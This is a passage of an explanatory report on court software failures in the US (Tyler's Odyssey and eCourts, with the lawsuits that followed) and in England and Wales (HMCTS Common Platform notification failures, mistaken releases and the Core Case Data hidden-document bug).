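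Tyler then blamed other companies. Tennessee reduces a defendant's liability by the share of fault that belongs to others, and in November 2018 Tyler named Global Tel*Link, Software AG and Sierra-Cedar, a contractor on the hub. Sierra-Cedar's answer led the plaintiffs to Sierra Systems, and Global Tel*Link's answer led them to Tetrus. By June 2019 the plaintiffs were suing all six companies. Their allegations against the five newer defendants are nearly identical, and the paragraphs on Sierra Systems and Tetrus end by accusing Sierra-Cedar, apparently through a copying mistake. More than two years into the case, the plaintiffs still could not say what each company had done wrong.

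Blame is hard to assign because a lost release order looks the same to a jailer whatever the cause. The clerk may not have entered it, Odyssey may not have sent it, the hub may have dropped the message, or the jail's system may have failed to match it to a prisoner. There may not have been a bug in any product. If the jail's system did not recognize Odyssey's code for a dismissal, the order could be lost even though both systems worked as designed. Finding the cause would require following individual orders through every company's logs. The county was best placed to demand those logs, but it was also a defendant and had its own reasons to prefer one explanation over another.

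### What the settlement paid and required

The parties reached a settlement in April 2021, and Mays approved it on 9 December that year in the *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee). The settlement covers about 3,500 people whom the jail held without legal authority between 1 November 2016 and 21 March 2021 because of the new computer system. That period begins with the week of paper records.

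Of the $4.9 million, $2.4 million went to the plaintiffs' lawyers for fees and expenses, and $140,000 went to eight plaintiffs who had represented the others. That left less than $2.4 million, or under $700 each if everyone eligible had filed a claim. The county paid half of the settlement, $2.45 million, according to Dries in *County Commission approves $2.45M settlement in jail tracking glitch lawsuit*. The rest presumably came from the companies or their insurers, but the court's order does not give a breakdown.

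Payments depended on how long the jail had held someone after they should have been released, and would be reduced proportionally if claims exceeded the money available. People held only briefly past that point got nothing, because any release takes some time to process. The plaintiffs had asked for about $2,000 an hour, or $144 million for an estimated 1,000 people held for three days each. By 19 November 2021, six weeks before the deadline, only 72 people had filed claims, worth $128,750 in total, or about $1,800 each on average.

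To file a claim, each person had to sign a form before a notary, under penalty of perjury. The administrator sent postcards to 13,160 addresses from Odyssey, which held the addresses people gave at booking. To protect people's privacy, the cards did not name them and were addressed to "Current Occupant" or similar. The cards went only to people booked by the end of June 2017. Both sides said this group included the vast majority of those affected, which suggests that most of the harm came in the first eight months, although the plaintiffs had alleged in 2019 that the problems were continuing.

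The settlement also required changes in practice, but only from the county. The sheriff's office must keep an office for admissions and releases, and it may not admit anyone without a warrant or a written charge. Prisoners who believe their release date has passed can file an emergency grievance. The jail has up to 72 hours to start investigating and up to five more days to propose a solution where one is appropriate. The process can take eight days in total, longer than Brown waited after a judge dismissed his case.

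For one year, the county's IT department also had to send the sheriff, the prosecutors and the public defender a periodic list of prisoners with multiple arraignments (first hearings on a charge), to catch people the courts had missed. This process resembles a limited form of reconciliation, but it does not include checking judges' release orders against the list of people still in jail. The order appoints no outside monitor, although the court kept the power to enforce the settlement.

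No defendant admitted liability. The defendants gave up their claims against one another, including any claim to be reimbursed for another's share of the damage. This ended the last proceedings in which a court might have decided which system had lost the release orders.

### Dallas County and Marion County

Dallas County moved from a 40-year-old system called Forvis to Odyssey on 16 May 2023. A year later Trahan Martinez (2024), in *Dallas County paid $160,000 to two men kept in jail*, reported that county commissioners had approved two settlements at the same meeting. One paid $100,000 to Chris McDowell, whom the jail had held for at least 50 days after a judge said he had served enough time. His lawyer blamed the new software and a release process that had long been slow. According to the Dallas Observer's account of the lawsuit, the switch cut some users off from an older database. Clerks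 then struggled to find the time already served that they needed to calculate prisoners' release dates.

The other settlement paid $60,000 to Ryan Harris. His lawyer, Jim Spangler, thought the switch to Odyssey was a mess but blamed this case entirely on the sheriff's department, which never sent the state proof that Harris had served his sentence. Almost all of the delay did come before Odyssey went live. A judge had said in February 2023 that Harris had served his time, and the jail released him in May. The county admitted no wrongdoing in McDowell's case. Clay Jenkins, who heads the county government, acknowledged that computer failures had caused major problems and said the county had added temporary staff to get people out on time.

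Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis, faced a class action in December 2014 over prisoners held too long, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Driver v. Marion County Sheriff*. The proposed settlement was more generous than Shelby County's, offering $40 for every hour past the limit (Top Class Actions, 2022). It covered 15,083 jail stays and 175,814 hours, and could have cost the county just over $7 million. The court scheduled a final hearing for July 2022.

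The Indiana plaintiffs sued the sheriff and the local government but not Tyler. They accused the sheriff of failing to deal with compatibility problems when the county adopted Odyssey. They also said in their complaint that other Indiana counties used Odyssey without the same problems, according to WFAE's *Company behind a digital court filing system in North Carolina*. If so, the cause was probably the way Marion County had connected Odyssey to its jail, or the jail's own procedures. A general defect in the software would then be less likely, but Tyler could still have done its part of the connection badly. Plaintiffs in North Carolina later cited the Indiana case against Tyler anyway, arguing that it should have led the company to expect such problems.

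## North Carolina since 2023: a statewide rollout and its lawsuit

North Carolina chose Tyler while prisoners in Shelby County were still suing the company. In June 2019 the state's Administrative Office of the Courts, which manages the court system, signed a $100 million contract with Tyler for a package called eCourts. According to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, the committee that picked Tyler from seven bidders had advised the state to investigate certain legal claims involving the company before committing. A spokesman for the courts said Tyler disclosed the pending litigation during the bidding.

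The most detailed account of what followed is the *Second Amended Complaint*, which 13 people filed in February 2024 against Tyler, three sheriffs and several court officials. It gives only the plaintiffs' side. Its strongest passages quote court officials' own letters and emails, but no court has tested its allegations about what went wrong inside the software.

### Warrants everywhere at once, cases in stages

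eCourts keeps court cases in Odyssey and keeps warrants, release orders and bonds in eWarrants, which Tyler built for North Carolina. Police rely on eWarrants to decide whether to arrest someone. When a clerk closes a case in Odyssey, the change is supposed to pass to eWarrants and deactivate the warrant.

The state launched eWarrants in all 100 counties in July 2022, more than a year late, but planned to introduce Odyssey in stages. The UNC School of Government (2021) published a schedule in which four pilot counties would start in July 2021, Mecklenburg County (which includes Charlotte) would follow that December, and the last counties would join by June 2024.

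The pilot counties of Wake, Harnett, Johnston and Lee started on 13 February 2023, more than 18 months late. Judges and court staff still had serious reservations. Three days before the launch, Chief Justice Paul Newby tried to calm them by email. "Obedience is ours," he wrote, but "outcomes belong to the Lord." Three days after the launch, Andrew Heath, then director of the court administration, called the rollout a success.

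### 573 defects in ten weeks

By 21 April the court administration had logged more than 573 software defects and reported them to Tyler, according to a letter that Ryan Boyce, Heath's successor, sent to a state legislator. Boyce said the defects ranged from minor configuration issues to errors that slowed the system badly, and that several high-priority defects had to be fixed before any more counties joined.

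The total is a poor guide to the number of wrongful arrests. A log like this mostly records faults that clerks can see, such as a frozen screen. A warrant that wrongly stays active causes no trouble in the clerk's office, and nobody may notice it until a police officer stops the person weeks later. Still, the visible faults were serious enough that Harnett County suspended nearly all its district court hearings for a week in March.

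Mecklenburg was due to go live in May 2023, but the administration postponed it until October, saying it wanted to confirm that Tyler's fixes for the known defects worked. At least one dangerous fault came to light in the meantime. In June, court administration staff met about an "Urgent Warrant Resets Correction". According to internal emails, the release orders for 179 warrants had been accidentally deleted, which returned those warrants to "unserved" status. People who had already cleared a warrant, or posted bond and gone home, could be arrested on it again. The plaintiffs do not say how many people were rearrested this way.

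### Warrants that outlived their cases

Kevin Spruill's case shows how one warrant can lead to several arrests. Police in Wake County arrested him on 11 February 2023, two days before Odyssey went live there, on a charge of obtaining property by false pretences. He saw a judge and posted bond on 15 February, but eWarrants still listed the warrant as active. On 4 March an officer pulled Spruill over and handcuffed him. Spruill showed his release papers, and the officer let him go and asked the sheriff's office to correct the system. Four days later, when he came to court for a hearing, a deputy shackled him and put him in a holding cell on the same warrant. The court later dismissed the charges.

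Hewlett (2026), in *The Company That Built eCourts Will Pay North Carolinians for Problems*, writes that all three arrests took place after the warrant had been served. According to the dates in the complaint, the first arrest was valid and the next two were errors. Either way, the officer who stopped Spruill on 4 March rightly reported the mistake, but the report did not prevent the next arrest.

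Police arrested Timia Chaplin, the first named plaintiff, on a warrant that a judge had already dismissed. She had missed a hearing in December 2022, and police first arrested her for it in March 2023. On 16 March the court dismissed the charges and the warrant, and Odyssey marked the case "resolved", but on 9 April police arrested her again on the same warrant. About a week later, during a traffic stop, she asked the officer to check the warrant, and it was still active. Her lawyers say that Tyler designed Odyssey to pass dismissals to eWarrants, but that it never passed on this one. They add that a better-trained officer would have known to look in Odyssey too.

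In September 2022 a judge struck a warrant against Rotesha McNeil as an error. In May 2023 a Johnston County deputy stopped her, heard that the case was over, and phoned the agency that owned the warrant, the Wake County sheriff's office, which said it was valid. McNeil spent about five hours in custody and had to post a $1,000 bond. The deputy's call was a hit confirmation, described in the first section, which can catch a stale entry only if the person answering checks something other than that entry. An employee in the clerk's office apologised the next day and said that somebody should have recalled the warrant. A few days later the elected clerk, Blair Williams, offered McNeil $300 if she would give up all claims against the clerk's office, the court administration and the state.

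Several other arrests began with the wrong code. When someone misses a hearing in North Carolina, the case is marked "called and failed", and a court can then issue an order for arrest. Yousef Jallal's marijuana case was dismissed on 6 June 2023 but was marked "called and failed". A court issued an order for his arrest in July, and a deputy jailed him for six hours in August. The next day Odyssey showed the case as dismissed, without any new hearing. The same mistake appeared in the records of Messiejah Bradley, who had completed a drug diversion programme, and Dennis Lassiter, who had been in the courtroom on the day he was recorded as absent and had spoken to the prosecutor.

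The interface does not explain these three arrests, because even a perfect exchange of data between Odyssey and eWarrants would have passed on the false "called and failed". The most likely cause is that a clerk picked the wrong entry, perhaps on an unfamiliar screen, though the plaintiffs blame the software. The cause of Qiana Robertson's arrest is less clear. Her hearing was moved from June to May 2023 without notice to her or her lawyer, and police arrested her after she missed it. Odyssey listed the reason for the change as "Reset by Court", but nobody in the clerk's or the prosecutor's office could say who had changed the date or why.

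### Mecklenburg's first four days

Mecklenburg County began using Odyssey on 9 October 2023. At noon that day a judge ordered the release of Sarah Fields, whom police had arrested two days earlier, without requiring her to pay anything. The jail let her go at 1.30 the next afternoon, 25 and a half hours later. Sayeline Nunez waited 26 and a half hours after a judge ordered her release on the system's second day.

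According to the plaintiffs, the jail held about 66 people well past their release in those first four days, and some waited two or three days. Before eCourts, releases took two to four hours. The delays got shorter, but in December the jail still needed more than 14 hours to release Thomas Hayward after he posted bond.

The evidence for a software cause is better here than in most of the arrests. Elizabeth Trosch, then the county's chief district judge, wrote in an email that an "integration issue" between eWarrants and Odyssey was keeping many people in custody even though they had met their release conditions. The Assembly dates Trosch's warning to eight days before the launch. The email that the plaintiffs cite is from 17 October, eight days after the launch, so it does not show that officials went ahead despite her warning.

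From 13 October, Tyler sent the court administration a daily report of integration failures, and clerks and magistrates corrected each one by hand. Alameda's court never seems to have set up this kind of reconciliation, and Shelby County accepted only a limited form of it years later, as part of a settlement. The reports are also good evidence that transfers between the two systems were failing, because Tyler itself produced them.

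Garry McFadden, the Mecklenburg sheriff, blamed both glitches and insufficient staff training. Before the launch, he had told other officials he was unsure his staff could operate the system. The plaintiffs say he should have had a paper release notice sent back to the jail with each prisoner, much as staff in Alameda and Sonoma counties had resorted to paper.

### The state's answer

The court administration says it investigated each report of a wrongful arrest or detention and did not substantiate that the software caused any of them. According to The Assembly, its officials have said the problems were within what one would expect from such a massive transition. The defendants largely attributed the plaintiffs' troubles to human error.

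Human error is a reasonable explanation for the false "called and failed" entries, but it is much harder to accept for Mecklenburg, given Trosch's email and the daily reports. Either human error or a software fault could explain the 179 deleted release orders, since the emails call the deletion inadvertent and a person running a correction could have caused it. The administration's claim is also narrower than it appears, because an arrest that resulted from a clerk's slip on a new and confusing screen would count as unsubstantiated, even though it might not have happened under the old system.

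In court, the state made an argument that did not depend on the cause. Elizabeth Curran O'Brien, a lawyer for the state, wrote in January 2024 that most of the complaints concerned orders for arrest that looked valid in eWarrants. Carolina Journal's *Judge allows eCourts lawsuit to proceed against vendor, Mecklenburg sheriff* quotes her argument that detaining someone on a warrant that looks valid "does not, without more, violate due process", even if it later turns out that a court had recalled it. If that is right, the Constitution does little to help someone like McNeil, because everyone who checked the screen saw the same information.

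### Who was left to sue

Chaplin and Paulino Castellanos filed the class action on 23 May 2023, about three months after the pilot launch. Castellanos, who has severe arthritis and often uses a wheelchair, was arrested in Lee County three days before the switch. Staff had scanned and uploaded his case file but could not find it in the new system, so his lawyer could not ask for a lower bond until five days later. By February 2024 the suit had 13 plaintiffs. The defendants included the director of the court administration, the clerks of three counties and the sheriffs of Wake, Lee and Mecklenburg.

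Most of the officials soon left the case. In May 2024 the plaintiffs dropped the court administrators, the clerks and the Lee County sheriff. According to The Assembly, they dropped the court officials because of a state Supreme Court ruling that extended governmental immunity to clerks. On 31 March 2025 federal district judge William Osteen dismissed the claims against Willie Rowe, the Wake County sheriff, because a statute protects sheriffs from negligence claims over how they carry out warrants.

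Osteen let two sets of claims continue. Three plaintiffs could pursue McFadden over their late releases, partly on the ground that the sheriff had failed to train his deputies on eCourts. All 13 could pursue Tyler, which sold the software, for negligence. The people who had chosen the launch date and entered the codes were out of the case because of immunity rules, so their absence is not evidence of who was most to blame.

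### Why Merced and Memphis mattered

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and caused the harm by doing so. A company does not owe that duty to everyone its product might affect, and the plaintiffs had no contract with Tyler. They needed to show that a careful company in Tyler's place would have foreseen that people could sit in jail because of faults in its software.

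Osteen found it plausible that earlier launches should have led Tyler to foresee the same problems in North Carolina. His order mentions the trouble in Merced, Cameron, Alameda and Shelby counties, and in Lubbock County, Texas, where officials admitted that switching to Odyssey had kept people in jail longer than necessary.

Tyler disputes that its software was to blame in several of these places, but the plaintiffs could show that the harm was foreseeable without proving that it was. Even if every late release in Shelby County came from another company's jail software or an overworked clerk, Tyler would still have learned that people can stay in jail when a court switches to Odyssey without a reliable link to the jail. It could then have insisted on testing that link or warned the state, and the plaintiffs accused it of failing to give such a warning. The fact that Tyler could have foreseen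 the harm does not by itself show that the company was careless or that its carelessness caused any particular arrest.

The state could also have foreseen the trouble, because its own selection committee had raised the legal claims and Tyler had disclosed the litigation. A jury might have assigned much of the blame to the court administration if immunity had not removed it from the case.

Tyler replied in April 2025 that the system "works as designed" and that it was merely a vendor, which could not be responsible for how others used its product, according to Law360's *CHAPLIN et al v. ROWE et al*. In Shelby County, the company could point to other firms that made the jail's software and the hub. That defence was weaker in North Carolina, where Tyler supplied both of the systems in the connection that Trosch described, Odyssey and eWarrants. "Works as designed" is also hard to reconcile with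 hundreds of logged defects and with Tyler's contractual warranty that its software would perform without defects. Tyler made that warranty to the state, though, and prisoners cannot necessarily enforce it.

Osteen, like Mays in the Shelby County case, was deciding only whether the claims could proceed. He wrote that his findings on Tyler's duty were preliminary and that whether any duty existed could be determined only at a later stage of the case.

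### A settlement before the evidence came out

The next stage was discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. This might have shown which transfers failed and when Tyler knew, but in March 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers complained that they had received "virtually nothing" for five months and then hundreds of thousands of documents at the last minute. In May they told the court that a sheriff's office was delaying the release of its records.

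On 3 June the nine remaining plaintiffs asked the judge to halt discovery because they had been negotiating with Tyler for months and were close to an agreement. On 17 September, Hewlett (2026) reported in *The eCourts Legal Saga May Be Over* that the two sides had settled and had until 16 October to file the final agreement, which a judge would then have to approve.

Under the terms Hewlett reported on 26 October, Tyler will create a fund to pay people who were wrongfully arrested or detained, potentially hundreds of North Carolinians. The company admits no wrongdoing, and its lawyer said in June that the claims had no merit. The agreement is with Tyler only, and the claims against McFadden were still pending in June.

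Like Tyler's settlement in Shelby County, this settlement ends the case against the company before any court has ruled on whether a maker of court software owes a duty to people arrested because of the software. Two federal judges have now allowed such claims past the first stage. Future plaintiffs can cite those decisions, which also give vendors a reason to settle.

### What the phases did and did not prevent

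The staged launch kept Odyssey's early faults away from most of the state. For almost eight months, 96 of the 100 counties kept using their old case systems while the pilot counties ran into hundreds of defects. The administration used the pause to fix some of them, and found the 179 deleted release orders before Mecklenburg joined.

The phased rollout of Odyssey gave no protection from eWarrants, which had gone live everywhere at once. In October 2022 a court dismissed a 2009 charge against Allen Sifford, for which police had never served the warrant. The following July, officers in Gaston County, which Odyssey had not yet reached, stopped Sifford over a dark licence-plate cover, found the warrant still active in eWarrants and held Sifford for more than 48 hours. In late 2022, before any county in the state was using Odyssey, Robert Lewis spent two days in jail in Guilford County over a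 restraining order that a court had dissolved years earlier.

The pilot did not make Mecklenburg's launch safe either. Chaplin's second arrest in April 2023 had already suggested that changes in Odyssey were not reaching eWarrants, and she sued in May. In October, on Mecklenburg's first day, a fault between the same two systems delayed releases from jail. The defect may have been different, but the pilot should have led the state to test that connection thoroughly in both directions, with release orders as well as dismissals. Clerks and jailers in each new county are also using the software for the first time, so eight months of practice in Raleigh had not trained the staff in Charlotte.

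In 2024 a group representing the state's district attorneys asked legislators to pause the expansion. Boyce refused, arguing that the old mainframes ran on "1959 technology" and became riskier every day. By the end of March 2025, 62 counties were using the system, and the administration expected to reach all 100 by the end of that year. The Assembly knew of no recent public complaints except from lawyers in Guilford County, who said eCourts still slowed their work. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that the later launches went better, because wrongful arrests come to light mainly when a lawyer or reporter looks for them, and small counties have fewer of both.

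The daily failure report, which began four days after Mecklenburg's launch, could have started with the pilots. Even then, it might have missed Chaplin's warrant, because it would not have included the dismissal if Odyssey never tried to send it. A direct comparison of the two systems, listing every warrant still active in eWarrants whose case Odyssey showed as resolved, would have found the warrant on 17 March, more than three weeks before police arrested her.

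## Criminal courts in England and Wales, 2021-2022: notifications that were never sent

The criminal courts of England and Wales, like North Carolina's, had error reports for their new system. For more than a year, these reports showed messages to other agencies going out normally, but about one in a hundred never arrived.

HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the government agency that runs the courts, began work on Common Platform in 2012 with the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases. The two planned to share one system. In 2021 they settled for a courts-only system linked to the prosecutors' own, and HMCTS wrote off £22.5 million of work, according to *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023), a report by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament. Common Platform went live in its first court, in Derby,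 in September 2020, and by November 2022 it was running in 172 criminal courts, 76% of the total.

### What happens when a clerk enters a result

Court staff enter the outcome of a case in Common Platform during the hearing, and the system immediately notifies the other agencies that have to act on it. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing that March, Gemma Hewison, who ran the court reform programme, explained that interfaces connect Common Platform to the police, the legal aid system and the driver licensing agency. The 43 police forces have different systems, so HMCTS tests the link with each force separately. Police staff still read the more complex results from the Crown Court, which handles serious cases, and type them into the Police National Computer.

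Common Platform had no such interface with prisons, the probation service or the contractors that fit electronic tags. Instead, HMCTS relied on email to deliver the system's notifications to them. Tags are worn on the body and show whether someone is obeying a curfew or similar order. If the email does not arrive, the contractor does not know that the person needs a tag.

Hewison called the speed of these notifications a key strength, because under the old systems other agencies might wait a day or so for a result. But that delay gave staff time to catch mistakes before the result left the court. Court staff told the NAO that Common Platform had fewer quality checks than its predecessors. They had to check high-risk orders, such as bail, themselves during the hearing.

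### Fifteen months of messages that looked sent

Between June 2021 and August 2022, 3,011 important notifications failed. Nick Goodwin, the chief executive of HMCTS, told the Public Accounts Committee that Common Platform had passed each message to a separate email system and recorded it as sent, but the email system could not cope with the volume and did not deliver them all. Goodwin said the agency had been "patrolling the boundaries of common platform in a purist way". Its error reports covered only Common Platform, so they did not show the failures.

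The recipients were badly placed to notice missing emails. A tagging contractor cannot know in advance whom a court will put on a curfew, so it cannot tell whether an email is missing or the court made no order. Nick Smith, a member of the committee, said he bet that the people who should have been tagged would have noticed, but unlike the people wrongly jailed in Alameda County, they had no reason to complain. Hewison said that some had gone up to six months without a tag.

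HMCTS learned of the fault because a clerk in Wales checked on one notification and found that it had not arrived. The agency then searched Common Platform's records and found the other missing notifications.

In December 2020, HMCTS's interim evaluation of the Derby court recorded concerns that notifications might not always reach other agencies. Two months later, HMCTS decided to go ahead with the national rollout without evaluating any other court first. An internal review later found that developers could release new features without meeting set criteria, and that people on the project cared more about adding features than about their quality.

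A trial in one court could not have shown how the email system would perform with half the country's courts using it. Each court that joined added to the load, so the phased rollout probably helped to cause the failure. But the Derby warning was reason enough to count the messages received as well as those sent, which would have exposed the missing ones whatever the cause.

### The manual check and the two-week pause

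HMCTS reviewed all 3,011 cases and investigated in depth the 367 where the missing message could have affected the outcome. It found disruption in 23% of those, or about 84 cases. In 35 of them, someone who should have been wearing a tag was not. The NAO does not break down the other 50 or so.

These figures are firmer than any from the American cases, because Common Platform kept a record of every notification and HMCTS could work through all the failures.

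In February 2023 HMCTS told the Law Gazette that the untagged people had committed no reported offences in that time, and that the failures were 1% of notifications. (A letter to the committee gave 0.8%, which implies about 375,000 notifications in all.) The lack of reported offences is reassuring about serious crime, but it doesn't show that they kept to their curfews, because without a tag there would usually be no record of a breach.

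HMCTS fixed the immediate problem by adding capacity to the email system. In September 2022 it paused the rollout for two weeks, delaying it at courts in Lancashire and South Yorkshire. That month the PCS union, whose members in the courts had voted to strike over Common Platform, announced that HMCTS had agreed to stop the rollout until early 2023. HMCTS denied this, according to Computer Weekly's *HMCTS Common Platform roll-out put 'avoidable pressure' on courts*.

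Antonia Romeo, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Justice, commissioned an independent technical review. It reported in November 2022 that there was no technical reason to halt the rollout, but raised concerns about data integrity, data sharing and how well the system would cope with growth.

A separate, longer review by HMCTS recommended working with the other agencies to find something more robust than email. Hewison accepted the criticism. She said that staff might look in the wrong mailbox, whereas a direct link between systems moves the data without anyone opening a message. But HMCTS could not make the change alone, because the receiving agency needs technology that can support the link. In the meantime, she said, HMCTS had extended its monitoring to check that emails were received. That deals with the 2021-2022 fault, but it does not show whether anyone has acted on an email.

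### Results said to have changed after entry

In the same month as the pause, *The British justice system is broken* (Clarke-Ezzidio, 2022), an article in the *New Statesman*, reported that lawyers and court staff had seen information vanish from Common Platform. They said that final rulings already in the system had also disappeared or changed. Many spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. In one reported case, the system did not alert a member of staff that they had missed a step, so a release order never reached the prison, and the prisoner spent several extra days there.

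These reports contain no names or case numbers, and nobody has shown that the software altered a ruling. Users told the NAO that pages could time out while they were entering results in court, losing what they had typed, which lends some support to the claim about vanishing entries. Timeouts would not explain a ruling that changed, but a colleague may have corrected it, since staff can amend a result and share it again. A log of who edited the entry, and when, would show whether that had happened in a particular case.

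Lawyers and staff said they had devised more than 100 workarounds for the system's faults, while the ministry put the number nearer 14. The staff's figure was closer to HMCTS's own register, which by the end of October 2022 listed more than 200 temporary processes and 250 workarounds, 50 of which were still active. According to Civil Service World's *HMCTS 'consistently underestimated' complexity of Court Reform Programme*, HMCTS had openly disputed the staff's concerns in the early months of the rollout.

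### Prisons still receive sentences by email

On 24 October 2025, Chelmsford prison mistakenly freed Hadush Kebatu, a sex offender it was supposed to hand over for deportation. That error happened inside the prison, but the government asked Lynne Owens to review mistaken releases more widely. *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (Owens, 2026) traced some of them to court records and to how courts pass those records on.

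More than three years after HMCTS was advised to replace email, prisons still depended on it. Owens found no interface between the courts' and prisons' systems. Warrants and sentences arrive in the inbox of each prison's offender management unit, the office that works out release dates, and staff copy the details into the prison's records. Hull prison's courts inbox received more than 60 emails in two hours. Courts often send documents at around 4.30pm or later, but the units usually stop checking at 5pm. Prison staff can also look up warrants in Common Platform, but they need to know there is something to look for.

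After an unrelated mistake, managers at Humber prison told staff to search the mailbox. The staff found an emailed warrant for a further 45-day term for someone the prison had already released. A receipt would have shown the email as delivered, even though nobody had acted on the warrant.

Emails also go to the wrong prison, partly because overcrowding forces courts to send people outside the usual area. A pilot at Wandsworth prison uses AI to redirect them, and in its first full week it found 15 misdirected warrants a day. Owens welcomed such tools but called them "sticking plasters". The review recommended that the government agree a technology strategy within 12 months, including a plan for an interface between the courts' sentencing records and the prisons' systems. If the government meets that deadline, the plan will be ready by February 2027, and the interface will come later. In its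 policy paper *Releases in error* (2026), the UK Government accepted the recommendations for changes that fall within its current spending period.

### When the wrong result arrives

A direct link would not help if the clerk had entered the wrong result. In March 2025 a judge at Bexleyheath Magistrates' Court, in London, sentenced someone to 20 weeks in prison. The clerk recorded a sentence without custody, and the person went free. That day, Common Platform emailed a warrant that could have exposed the mistake, but the custody manager on duty at the court did not see it. The warrant also went to the wrong prison, which neither acted on it nor forwarded it. The person was at large for 255 days and committed another offence. The error was discovered only because of the new case.

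In October 2025 a clerk at Norwich Crown Court recorded a defendant as bailed in two cases, although the defendant should have stayed in custody on one of them. Peterborough prison released the defendant, whom Owens describes as vulnerable, the next day. There was no plan for managing the risk, and four weeks passed before prosecutors told the court that the defendant was no longer in custody.

Such errors have also occurred with Xhibit, the older Crown Court system. In 2023 a prison released a man after prosecutors dropped a case against him under an alias. The prison had never received the remand warrants in his real name, which should have come through Xhibit. He was at large for 230 days. Even so, clerks told Owens that they preferred Xhibit because they could enter a result in stages. Common Platform makes them re-enter every part of a case each time, even the parts that have not changed,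 which creates more chances for mistakes.

### The new controls on warrants

In November 2025 the government announced a plan on mistaken releases. HM Courts & Tribunals Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), which also discloses a fault that hid documents in civil, family and tribunal cases, describes two measures that followed. The first is an urgent warrant query unit, which prison staff can contact when an unclear warrant might lead them to free someone wrongly or hold them unlawfully. The second is an instruction reminding court staff to confirm every imprisonment order with the judge or magistrates before finalising it.

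The unit can help only if someone has doubts, and Peterborough prison had no obvious reason to question a bail decision that came from the court. The instruction targets the right kind of error, but it mostly reinforces an existing rule. According to Owens, Crown Court clerks have since 2018 had to write the sentence in a log, get the judge's written confirmation in a separate system, and then enter the sentence in Common Platform, which issues the warrant. The prison therefore acts on an entry that the clerk makes after the judge has confirmed the log. Owens found that Common Platform has no audit function that would let clerks check results and warrants for errors. Software that compared the approved sentence with the final entry, and held back the warrant if they differed, would be a stronger control.

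HMCTS has also set up a team to review its key procedures, but it will not complete a formal audit of whether courts comply with them until 2026-27.

In October 2025 HMCTS found that 74 restraining orders issued through Common Platform, out of more than 123,000 issued since 2020, wrongly included the victim's address. A restraining order is sent to the person it is meant to keep away from the victim. HMCTS blamed human error but added technical controls to the system in response.

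### How many errors come from the courts

No reliable count exists of mistaken releases that began with an error in a court record. Prisons in England and Wales freed 179 people in error between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Q Radio's *179 prisoners freed in error in England and Wales in single year*. The total for April to October 2025 was first announced as 91 but later rose to 129, probably because some errors surfaced late. The UK Government's *Releases in Error* (2026), its full response to Owens, explains that the official figures leave out cases where a prison correctly followed an order that court staff had recorded wrongly. On a literal reading, that excludes the Norwich case.

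At Owens's urging, the Ministry of Justice checked a random sample of 386 releases that nobody had reported as errors. Two were early, by two days and five days. Prisons had held another 14 people too long, usually by a few days at most, but in one case by 12 days. Owens considered the sample too limited to give a reliable rate of mistaken releases. The prison service's annual statistics do not include a figure for overdetentions.

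## British tribunals and civil courts, 2019-2026: documents hidden from case files

HMCTS runs the civil courts, family courts and tribunals on a database called Core Case Data, which is separate from the criminal courts' database. Judges, lawyers, caseworkers and members of the public use it through services such as MyHMCTS and Judicial Case Manager to file evidence and follow cases. For about five years, Core Case Data sometimes left medical records, contact details and other evidence out of the case file shown on screen.

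The Social Security and Child Support Tribunal, which hears appeals over benefits and child maintenance, seems to have been worst affected by the fault. An appeal over a refused disability benefit may depend on a single letter from a doctor. The fault meant that a judge could decide such a case without seeing the letter or knowing that it existed.

### In storage but out of view

In a statement in Today's Family Lawyer's *HMCTS IT bug could have caused documents to go missing*, HMCTS says users could not see some documents, but the documents stayed in the system's storage.

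In *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, a written answer to an MP on 22 September 2025, the justice minister Sarah Sackman blamed the fault on "the way that services were interacting with the Core Case Data (CCD) database" (Sackman, 2025). The services are the separate programs for benefit appeals, family cases and so on, which all read from the database and write to it. In July 2026 the annual report of HM Courts & Tribunals Service added that the fault was triggered in some cases where several people acted on the same file at the same time, for example by uploading documents.

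These descriptions fit a well-known programming error, the "lost update", in which two programs save the same record and one erases the other's change. Suppose a case record lists two documents. A claimant's program loads the record to add a doctor's letter, and a caseworker's program loads it a moment later, before the first has saved, to add a hearing notice. The claimant's program saves a list of three documents. The caseworker's program, still working from the old list of two, adds the hearing notice and saves its list over the first. The letter is still in storage, but the case record no longer points to it, so it disappears from the screen and neither person gets an error message.

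The usual protection is to give each record a version number that goes up with every save. If the caseworker's program tried to save a change to version 1 after the record had reached version 2, the database would reject the change until the program had loaded the newer copy.

HMCTS has not confirmed that a lost update caused the error. Neither its annual report nor Sackman's answer describes the error in that much detail, and a different fault, such as one that set the wrong viewing permissions when two actions collided, could also hide a document. A lost update is still the most likely explanation, partly because the BBC reported that the bug had overwritten some evidence as well as hiding it.

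If this account is right, staff can find a hidden document by searching the storage for files that no case record lists. But an overwritten data field, such as an address, has no separate file, so staff could recover it only if the system had kept earlier versions of the record.

A fault that occurs only when two people act at once is easy to miss in testing, because a tester working alone on a case will never trigger it.

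The American cases mostly involved one vendor, Tyler, but HMCTS had its platform custom-built. Sackman listed ten main suppliers that had worked on it since 2016, including Atos, Capgemini and CGI, and blamed none of them.

### Warnings from 2019, a fix in 2025

The BBC made the fault public in August 2025 in *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing*. The story drew on a leaked internal report, documents released under freedom of information law and several people inside HMCTS.

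HMCTS introduced the software in 2018. According to the leaked report, senior technical staff gave repeated warnings from 2019. HMCTS says it identified the problem in 2023, and the Law Gazette dates the technical issues to between 2020 and January 2025. If the warnings began in 2019 and the fault in 2020, the first warnings may have been about other losses of data, or about a weakness in the design that later caused this fault. The fault may also be older than HMCTS believes.

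In March 2024 officials prepared a briefing for the chief executive. They had first rated the risk to proceedings as "high" and thought it "very likely" that the fault could affect the outcome of cases. They also expected "severe reputational impact to HMCTS".

By then, an HMCTS team had done a first manual check of only some of the benefits tribunal's cases from the previous three months, although the bug had probably been there for years. The team identified 609 cases with possible problems, looked further into 109 of them, and found a "potentially significant impact" in one. The briefing suggested that staff following normal court procedure would spot and correct anything odd. HMCTS then lowered the risk to "low" and decided that "no further checks" were needed.

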